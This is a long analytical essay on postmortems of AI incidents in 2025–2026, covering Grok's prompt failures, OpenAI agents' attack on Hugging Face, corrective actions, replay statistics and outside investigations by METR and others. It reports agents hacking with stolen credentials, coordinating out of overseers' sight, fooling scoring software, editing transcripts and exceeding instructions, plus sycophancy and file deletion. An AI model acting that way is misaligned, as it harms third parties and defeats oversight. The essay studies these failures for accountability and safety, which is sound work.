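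As a technical account, this is the best of xAI's three. It has a timeline, an experiment and an apology, and it blames no individual. But xAI published no figures from the experiment and did not explain why the retired instructions were still in the code, who approved the update, or whether anyone tested it. The timeline also raises a question about the monitoring team promised in May. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI noticed the bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before it shut the bot off.

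Publishing the prompts had not worked as promised either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders had no chance to object to it. Willison suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically on deployment, since the manual process was clearly inadequate.

The published prompts did contain a related instruction. According to PolitiFact, xAI had updated them over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt on the day of the failure, so xAI may at first have suspected this line. The apology, as quoted by Engadget, concerns only the retired instructions. A week after the failure,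 xAI went back to a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. xAI's experiments may have shown that the line didn't cause the failure, but xAI could easily have said so. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether anyone weighed the risk before putting the line back.

### Blaming a vendor or a "rogue" model

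Companies can also shift blame from their own staff to outsiders, most obviously vendors. Sometimes a vendor did contribute. After the July 5 incident, OpenAI reported a flaw to the maker of its server software, and that flaw was presumably real. But OpenAI decided to connect agents to the server, and to keep running them after it saw them misuse the server. A developer that writes "our supplier misconfigured the system" leaves out its own decisions about what to ask for and what to check.

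Taking sole responsibility for the fixes, as Anthropic did over its outside test environment, can also hide the vendor's side of the story. The best account of a misunderstanding would describe what each company believed the other had done and why it believed that.

Calling a model "rogue" is more complicated, because a model can produce a kind of testimony, and investigators have good reason to use it. In February, Grok printed the instruction about Musk and Trump when a user asked for its instructions, and Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. In May, before xAI had explained anything, Grok wrote to users that it "was instructed to address the topic of 'white genocide'", and CNBC got similar answers from several accounts. xAI's statement later that day agreed with these answers. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, an agent's written reasoning addressed whether its attack was authorized,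 and the agent continued anyway. An investigator who ignored such evidence to avoid seeming to blame a machine would leave out a cause.

But a model can report on only some things. It can often repeat text it has been given, although it sometimes invents plausible text. It cannot determine who wrote the text it was given or why. NDTV (2025) reports that when Grok replied to xAI's statement in May, it wrote that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompts. The quoted statement does not identify an employee. Grok had probably picked up the idea from posts or news stories, and it had no better information than anyone else reading them. Willison's post has a similar example. A user thought Grok 4 Heavy had instructions to hide its prompt, but this may have been a display error, and a prompt that it did show may have come from a web search.

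The argument against calling a model "rogue" is that the word suggests it has escaped from what people set it up to do. In July, Grok was largely following xAI's instructions to be engaging and match the tone of the thread, and some threads were full of extremists. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated," which makes the failure sound like a weakness in Grok's character that bad users exploited. His explanation leaves out that xAI's instructions encouraged Grok to please people. Engadget also notes that Grok sometimes posted Nazi references without being asked to.

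In its apology, xAI made nearly the opposite claim. *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as writing that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model." Some evidence supports blaming the prompt. The Decoder reports that a business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions answered political questions much more neutrally than the public one. But xAI's experiment could show only that the instructions were necessary for the failure, not that the model played no part in it. Another model given the same instructions might have refused to praise Hitler. And if Grok had once used these instructions without praising Hitler, something else must have changed since.

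A postmortem can cover both the model's reasoning and the company's decisions. "The agent concluded that the scoring software would check its method, so it kept attacking" is a legitimate finding, and it becomes an excuse only if the account stops there. The postmortem should also explain why training had rewarded that kind of persistence and why the people running the test had left it unmonitored, which makes it unnecessary to call the agent "rogue".

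### Executives and their deadlines

The practical argument for blamelessness applies to executives as well as engineers, because executives also know things investigators need, such as why a launch date mattered. OpenAI's second post refers to executives only as "we," so "We decided to launch the model" could mean a product manager or the chief executive. The Times reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but not who made the final decision.

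Anonymity works less well for executives. Most readers of a postmortem won't know who "the engineer on call" was, but everybody knows who the chief executive is. Leaving out executives' decisions for this reason is tempting but unfair to everyone else, because executives set the conditions in which other people decide.

When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning." Grok's answer later changed to low fertility rates, a favorite concern of Musk's, according to WUSF (2025). Nobody can retrain and properly test a large model overnight, so an engineer with that deadline can do little except edit the system prompt, and has almost no time to check what else the edit changes. Mowshowitz suspected that a similar demand was also behind the February change, but he had no direct evidence.

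He also suggested that the employee might have been guessing at what Musk wanted, which he called "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent." Babuschkin had written that "Elon was not involved at any point," which denies that Musk ordered or approved the change but doesn't address whether the employee made it to please him. An investigator applying Reason's substitution test would ask whether another xAI engineer, seeing Grok insult the company's owner in public, might have done the same. If so, Musk's known opinions were a contributing cause even if he didn't know about the change. An extra reviewer might not help, because the reviewer would also work for Musk.

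A target can have the same effect as a deadline. In October 2025, six months after the sycophancy episode, Turley told OpenAI's staff that they faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen," and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. The goal is not improper, but the next person who has to weigh testers' unease against a good return rate will know about it, and an honest postmortem would include it among the pressures on that person.

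Executives differ from engineers most when it comes to consequences. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by a parent over the death of her child Alice, alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and cut safety testing for GPT-4o from months to one week before its original release. An investigator could still examine the alleged decision without blame by asking what Altman knew about competitors' plans, what the safety team had told him, and why a week seemed long enough. The answers might be reasonable, or they might show that he dismissed a specific warning without looking into it, which would not count as an honest mistake under a just culture.

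Postmortems should explain executives' decisions in the same neutral terms as everyone else's, but boards and courts should still be able to hold executives accountable. The promise not to punish works for engineers because it comes from their managers, who give up some power by making it, whereas a chief executive who makes the same promise to himself gives up none.

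## Choosing corrective actions and testing that they work

Once investigators understand a failure, the team has to decide what to change and then check whether it worked. Software teams can do both fairly well because an engineer can read a code change and test it. Both tasks are harder with a trained model, because nobody can read the change and testing it takes far more runs than most people would guess.

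### Google's rules for action items

*Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017), Google's fullest guidance on action items, warns that a team that leaves an item undone implicitly accepts a repeat of the outage. It reports that lack of follow-up was the most common shortcoming across thousands of Google postmortems.

Some items stall because of their wording. The article recommends that each item start with a verb, lead to a result, have a narrow scope, and make clear when the work is finished. "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" fails because the investigation has no clear end. The article suggests instead adding an alert for when the service returns more than 1% errors. Similarly, instead of telling engineers to check a database change by hand, it recommends software that checks every such change automatically. Google quotes the engineer Dan Milstein on this point: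 "Let's plan for a future where we're all as stupid as we are today." Reminders to be careful fade, and the next person on duty may never have received them.

Each item also needs one owner, a tracking number and a priority based on the risk that the failure will recur. Google requires at least one item from the top two of its four priority levels after any incident that users could see. Its engineers closed high-priority items faster on average, but among the items still open, those at the second-highest level had been open almost as long as those at the lowest, so a high priority did little to get stalled items finished. Google's remedies include regular reviews by senior managers and small rewards for the engineers who close the most items. Lunney and colleagues also advise closing items that nobody will have time for, since they distract from the rest.

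Another common mistake is to fix only the exact failure that occurred. According to the article, incidents seldom repeat but sometimes "rhyme." The two rounds of complaints about Anthropic's Claude may be an example. After the first, the company promised to run continuous evaluations on the systems that serve users, but the problems behind the second came from Claude Code, a layer above those systems. An action item to test the complete product as customers use it would have had a better chance of catching both sets of problems.

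Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like discussing action items during incident reviews* (2024) argues that discussing action items in the review meeting takes time away from learning how the system behaved. A team can avoid most of this conflict by using the review to agree on what happened and choosing the fixes at a later meeting.

OpenAI found that Codex tended to delete a file and recreate it after a failed edit. The invented action items below show how the rules apply to this behavior. Each would also need an owner, a priority and a deadline.

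| Weak item | Stronger item |
|---|---|
| Train the model to be more careful with files | Retrain, and release only if the model deletes no files in 3,000 new tasks where an edit fails |
| Remind users to keep backups | Make the harness save a copy before the model can delete any file |
| Improve monitoring of deletions | Page the on-call engineer if deletions after failed edits exceed 1 in 10,000 sessions |
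| Look into failed edits | List the ten most common causes of failed edits and fix the top three in the editing tool |

The backup is probably the best of these, because it limits the damage whatever the model does. An engineer can also verify it in a few minutes by reading the code and deleting a test file. The retraining item is well worded, but it is the hardest to verify.

### Retraining and rolling back

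A developer has to infer from a retrained model's behavior whether it has lost a habit, and that behavior can mislead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings of a harmful request from one that reliably avoids the harm. The first kind passes a test that uses familiar wordings, but complies when someone rephrases the request in the past tense or translates it. Similarly, a coding agent might learn not to delete files after a failed edit but still overwrite them after a failed download.

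Retraining can also damage behavior that was fine. Goodfire's relabeled training data slightly reduced OLMo 2's math ability, and Anthropic had weak evidence that tasks on accepting failure made Mythos 5 lazy. So after a repair, a developer has to repeat its other tests as well as the test for the original fault.

Rolling back to an earlier version is quicker, and the developer already knows roughly how that version behaves, but its faults return too. In April 2025, OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that Altman had called too sycophantic. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test suite that measures how often OpenAI's models follow the company's written rules for behavior. GPT-5 Thinking complied 89% of the time, against 80% for the older reasoning model o3, so going back to o3 to escape some new fault would have nearly doubled the rate of rule-breaking on this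 test. The comparison is a little unfair to o3, because OpenAI changed the rules after training it.

*V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (Foretellix, 2026), by a verification engineer who spent decades testing computer chips and self-driving cars, recommends combining the two methods. The developer returns to the last checkpoint known to be good, trains in a repair and tests it, then repeats the later reinforcement learning and tests again, because that later training may undo the repair. This is expensive. Repairing the finished model would be cheaper, but the engineer considers it an open question whether that works.

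The method also depends on knowing which checkpoints are good. OpenAI trained its main research model for weeks while agents were using a message board that the company's leaders did not know about. Any "good" checkpoint from that period would have been trained under the same bad conditions.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-task model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company corrected a model that was already in use internally. The general-purpose model was designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it sometimes exceeded its instructions to finish a task. In one case, it followed directions in the task's materials instead of an explicit order. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behavior, so the company paused access and worked on the model and its safeguards.

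OpenAI first turned the observed failures into new tests, and reports that better results on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to retain them. A new monitor reads the whole session instead of judging one action at a time, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

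Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

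Pausing a useful model was a real sacrifice, and the changes aim to detect failures and limit their damage as well as prevent them, as Google recommends. But the evidence that they worked is weak, because OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, how often the model misbehaved in them, or what share of the misbehavior the monitor caught. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model would not necessarily attempt the same action again, because its behavior is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect. A replay tests the monitor only if the model attempts to misbehave, so the number of attempts matters more than the number of replays.

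The severity ratings may also be too low. In one of the missed cases, a command could have done damage but timed out before it ran. A low rating for that case could reflect outcome bias, because the timeout was luck and is weak evidence of how the model will act next time. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often. It says this hasn't weakened them, but it reports no new replays of the adjusted version.

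Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for the pause and for its candor, but argues that the fixes mostly catch the model's attempts to exceed its instructions without removing its tendency to make them. He doubts that the model had just forgotten its instructions. OpenAI gave memory as one example of what it had improved. Memory can matter, since Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 about scope worked much less well after a few more turns. But Mythos 5 is a different company's model, and even a fresh reminder did not always keep it within scope. To answer Mowshowitz's objection, OpenAI would need to publish how often the retrained model still tries to exceed its instructions in a sealed environment with the monitor switched off.

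OpenAI also doesn't say what result would have kept the model offline. Without a threshold chosen in advance, people who want the model back can find reasons to accept almost any result. The company later set a 30-minute limit for deciding whether an alert should pause a run, and a rule for ending a pause would be just as useful.

### Whether the tests covered the broken rule

The same verification engineer, in a July 2026 post for Foretellix (2026), noticed that OpenAI's account leaves out the rule that the model broke. That rule is public. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Text that a model finds in files or on web pages has no authority by default, but a user may implicitly give it some. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature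 normally wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. If the user may want the model to follow such instructions, but doing so could cause serious side effects, the model should ask first.

In the engineer's reading, the model broke these rules twice, by giving the task's materials priority over an explicit order and by taking an irreversible step without asking. Engineers in safety-critical fields take it as a sign that the process has failed when tests miss a violation of a written requirement and the public explanation doesn't cite that requirement. Citing it leads the team to ask why its tests of that rule were inadequate, when it might otherwise just add one more test based on the incident.

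A week later the engineer added a count of the prompts in OpenAI's public test suite. The suite had 47 prompts for the general rule about following the chain of command, but none for the disputed clause on users implicitly lending authority to other text. It also had none for the four clauses on controlling side effects or the two on confirming before an irreversible action. The engineer conceded that OpenAI's practice was better than the first version of the post had assumed, because the company links its tests to individual clauses.

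OpenAI had given a reasonable reply before the criticism appeared. Guo and Wolfe wrote in March that the suite, which has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, covers only text conversations, mostly simple, everyday ones. OpenAI uses internal tests to measure how models behave as agents, so the absence of public prompts doesn't show that it never tested the clause. But OpenAI says its existing evaluations had missed these failures. Either the internal tests did not cover the situation or they covered a version that was too easy, and outsiders can't tell which.

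In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers describe how they make models follow their written rules and report how well the models comply. Publishing the number of internal tests for each clause would be a useful start, because it would expose gaps in testing without revealing the prompts. Outsiders can also do some of this testing. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts, and found consistent gaps between the rules and the models' behavior.

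It also matters who grades the answers. Foretellix advises keeping the tester independent of the builder, and warns that a model used to check a closely related model may miss the same errors. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers in OpenAI's suite and also received the highest score. This may be a coincidence, and OpenAI checked its grading instructions against human judgments, but a second grader from another company would help show whether it is.

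### How much a clean set of replays proves

Suppose a developer repairs a model, replays the failure 300 times and sees no misbehavior. If the repaired model still fails at a rate p, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

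This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

So 300 clean runs are compatible with as many as 10,000 failures in a million. The true number may be far lower or even zero, but the test can't show that. Doctors face the same problem with complications they haven't yet seen. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that zero observed events does not mean zero risk.

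Kaur defends such tests against critics who call them worthless. A few hundred prompts are enough to check for a failure that would otherwise occur in 1% of runs. Checking for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs requires about 300,000 clean trials, and Kaur thinks developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger tests. For a coding agent that deletes files, a harness that makes deletion reversible would be better evidence.

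The calculation also assumes that the developer tests only one repair, once. A repair that leaves a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs by luck. If a team tries five such repairs in turn and ships the first to pass, the chance that one gets through rises to about 23%. The team can reduce this risk by running a fresh set of tests on whichever version passes.

The developer should also run the tests on the faulty model, as Kaur recommends, because a clean result means little if that model would usually have passed too. If the faulty model misbehaved in only 1% of replays, it would have an 82% chance of getting through 20 replays without a failure. Twenty clean replays of the repaired model would then be almost no evidence of improvement.

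### Replays of known cases and fresh variants

Replays are rarely independent in the way the formula requires. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 12 known incidents, each replayed 25 times. Runs of the same incident tend to turn out alike, so each extra one adds less information. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per incident and ρ is the correlation between them. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the 300 runs are worth about 88, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 3.4%. If every replay of an incident always turned out the same way, the developer would really have only 12 observations, and the bound would be 22%. (Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, and recommends a fuller statistical model for published figures.)

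Even these bounds apply only to situations like the 12 incidents. The developer has probably also used those incidents to design the repair, and perhaps to train the model, so the model is most likely to behave well on them. Replays are still worth running because they take little effort and quickly show when a repair has failed, but passing them is much weaker evidence about the model's general tendency than passing new cases would be.

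Foretellix therefore suggests generating new cases by varying the features that mattered in the incident. For the long-task model, these would include where an instruction comes from, how it conflicts with other instructions, whether the action is reversible, and whether the conflict comes early, midway or late in the run. The test software would pick a random value for each feature, build a scenario the model has never trained on, and record whether the model followed the higher authority, raised the conflict or did neither. The developer could then report results for each combination of values tested and see which combinations were missed.

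The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of conditions tested. Three sources of instruction, three kinds of conflict, two levels of reversibility and three positions in the run make 54 combinations. Spreading 300 runs evenly across them gives five or six each, which is too few to show that any one combination is safe. Bounding the failure rate at 1% for every combination would take 16,200 runs without a failure, which may be impractical for a model that works for hours or days on one task. It makes sense to spend most of the runs on the combinations that caused the incident and those where a failure would do the most harm.

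Developers can also learn more from each case by measuring how often it produces the failure, instead of marking it as passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many seemingly safe requests have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, and that the riskiest few account for much of the danger. They convert each request's probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

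That is accurate enough to tell a developer whether a repaired model is likely to fail at scale, but the forecast depends heavily on those ten scores and assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, but for a task that lasts hours, a developer would have to run each case many times to estimate that probability.

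## Letting outsiders investigate

A company's blameless postmortem of its own failure can still be wrong. Protecting staff from punishment gives them less reason to hide things, but the company still has lawsuits, customers and trade secrets to think about. It also decides how far back to look, which records to search and which questions to ask, and it can choose badly without meaning to mislead anyone.

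Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models missed one of the four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found it only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

How useful an outside inquiry is depends on its terms: which questions and dates it covers; which records, employees and models investigators can reach; how long they have; who pays them; and who controls what they publish. Good terms in one area can't make up for bad ones in another. For example, complete transcripts of what a model did won't explain why a manager dismissed an alert if the inquiry doesn't cover the manager's decision.

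### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's models had come to attack Hugging Face earlier that month. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their findings and the conditions they worked under. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

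The agreement listed seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did that change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the hacking test itself contribute to the behavior?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The other six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind.

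The investigators had no mandate to ask how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. It covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The inquiry therefore examined the agents' actions but almost nothing that people at OpenAI did. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the explanation of the missed warnings in May and June still depends on the company's own account.

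Within these limits, the investigators had good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data.

They also couldn't query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable security measure, but it meant they couldn't replay the incident with one condition changed. The inquiry's conclusions about motive therefore depend heavily on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence Anthropic had trusted too much in July.

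The findings changed a lot between visits. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection overrepresented agents that joined the attack, so it couldn't show how many declined. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these. From this fuller set, Wijk and colleagues estimated that of 533 agents on the board in the hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

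The last visit also corrected a misunderstanding about a name that kept appearing on the board. It had looked like the title of a project phase, but it usually referred to an agent that had handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the published account would probably have missed or misdescribed one of the main coordinators.

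On the agents' motive, the investigators reached the same conclusion as OpenAI's August report, which drew partly on their work.

### Using AI to read the records

Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, or about eight minutes for each of 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, and reading one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) at a normal pace takes about 50 hours.

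The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of it by hand. The investigators found several errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

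The analysis agents were also credulous. Wijk and colleagues write that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no specific sign that Sol was lying to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had been.

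The investigators were also cautious because the agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations they found were small and easy to spot. The true share is probably higher, because subtle changes would be harder to detect and the automated search missed at least one alteration that the investigators knew about. Engineers can usually trust server logs after an ordinary outage, since a crashing server doesn't edit them to get a better score. After an incident like this one, investigators need a copy of the records that the agents had no access to.

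The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but they also say an inquiry on this scale would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both claims are probably true. A future inquiry could have people read a random sample of transcripts in full and count what the analysis agents missed. Having another company's model analyze the same sample would help show whether a model judges related models more leniently.

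### Whether the inquiry set a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues call their work "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming and praise the company for involving outsiders while its own investigation was still going. The extra visits support this view, since OpenAI could have refused to supply the data missing from the first two drafts.

Critics object that OpenAI chose the dates, questions and evidence, and would choose whether to invite anyone next time. Some say such an inquiry should not be called independent. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. The private version of the report had more than 100, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. According to their summary statement,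 OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

The investigators concede part of the criticism in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and they write that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions. Any inquiry that depends on an invitation will face the same pressure.

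The report still includes many findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, such as the agents' extensive efforts to fool OpenAI's scoring software. It is good evidence about the agents, but not about how well OpenAI responded. Readers who hear that outsiders investigated the incident could easily assume it is evidence about both.

METR had asked for much more in a proposal for investigating such incidents, which it published on July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned,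 whether they deceived anyone or colluded, and whether they would have gone further under different conditions. They would then look for the causes in training and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address them.

To do this, investigators would need to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. METR would also like the developer to run some experiments that retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behavior disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower early inquiries giving the public the basic facts. By that standard, the work at OpenAI was a narrow early inquiry, and nobody outside the company appears to have published the full investigation.

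Even METR's full plan, which would cover safeguards and include interviews with staff, aims mainly to explain the "motives" of the agents. An investigator in the NTSB's position would also want to know why the people on call on June 27 let the run continue.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

After the incidents of summer 2026, several companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them for longer periods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, would benefit from more access, but its argument is sound because the agents had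 been leaving each other messages since May and the main model was never meant for release.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it had signed an agreement with METR about its own four incidents. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a report on them. But it has published other work done inside the company, and the terms improved over the autumn.

The terms of an earlier outside review were poor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it, though it redacted nothing.

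Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announces "employee-like" access for a team from METR. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes more of the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't block publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

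METR has already used its greater access to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same work shows how much redaction can still remove. METR also published a separate assessment that day, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and perhaps from the assessment too, which is broader than the categories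 it had announced in October. The work had begun in August, so older terms may have applied.

When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the full report. White, the head of the company's British office, wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

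The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published intact, while the assessment based on much better access was published without most of its best evidence. This is probably because the reviewers in the first case had seen much less secret information. Conclusions based on greater access tend to be better founded but harder for anyone else to check.

Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks this is a serious problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends on judgment, and other researchers can't improve that judgment or build standards from it if they never see the evidence. Anthropic also writes, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there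 are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No," arguing that METR has too few people for the job and that whatever authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies." An accountant with ties that close would often have to withdraw from an audit. METR's November disagreement with Anthropic, which came after the essay, suggests that these ties don't prevent it from criticizing the company. The ties might still affect its judgment in close cases, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

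### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR intends to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, while Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the assessors, gives the most detailed terms. It describes a six-week review of selected tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, reward hacking and similar behavior. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also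 receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Two of the publication rules would seriously hinder an incident investigation. One is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If METR and Redwood had conducted their inquiry under this rule, they could not have published anything about the model behind 95% of the agents.

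The other rule concerns conversations with staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks by employees. But people often don't write down the reasons for their decisions. If the responders told an investigator why they let the June 27 run continue, the investigator might have no other way to prove it.

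OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but points out that Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, a pledge these pilots do not fulfill.

### Comparison with an aviation investigation

| | NTSB after a crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
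|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides there will be an inquiry | The law | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
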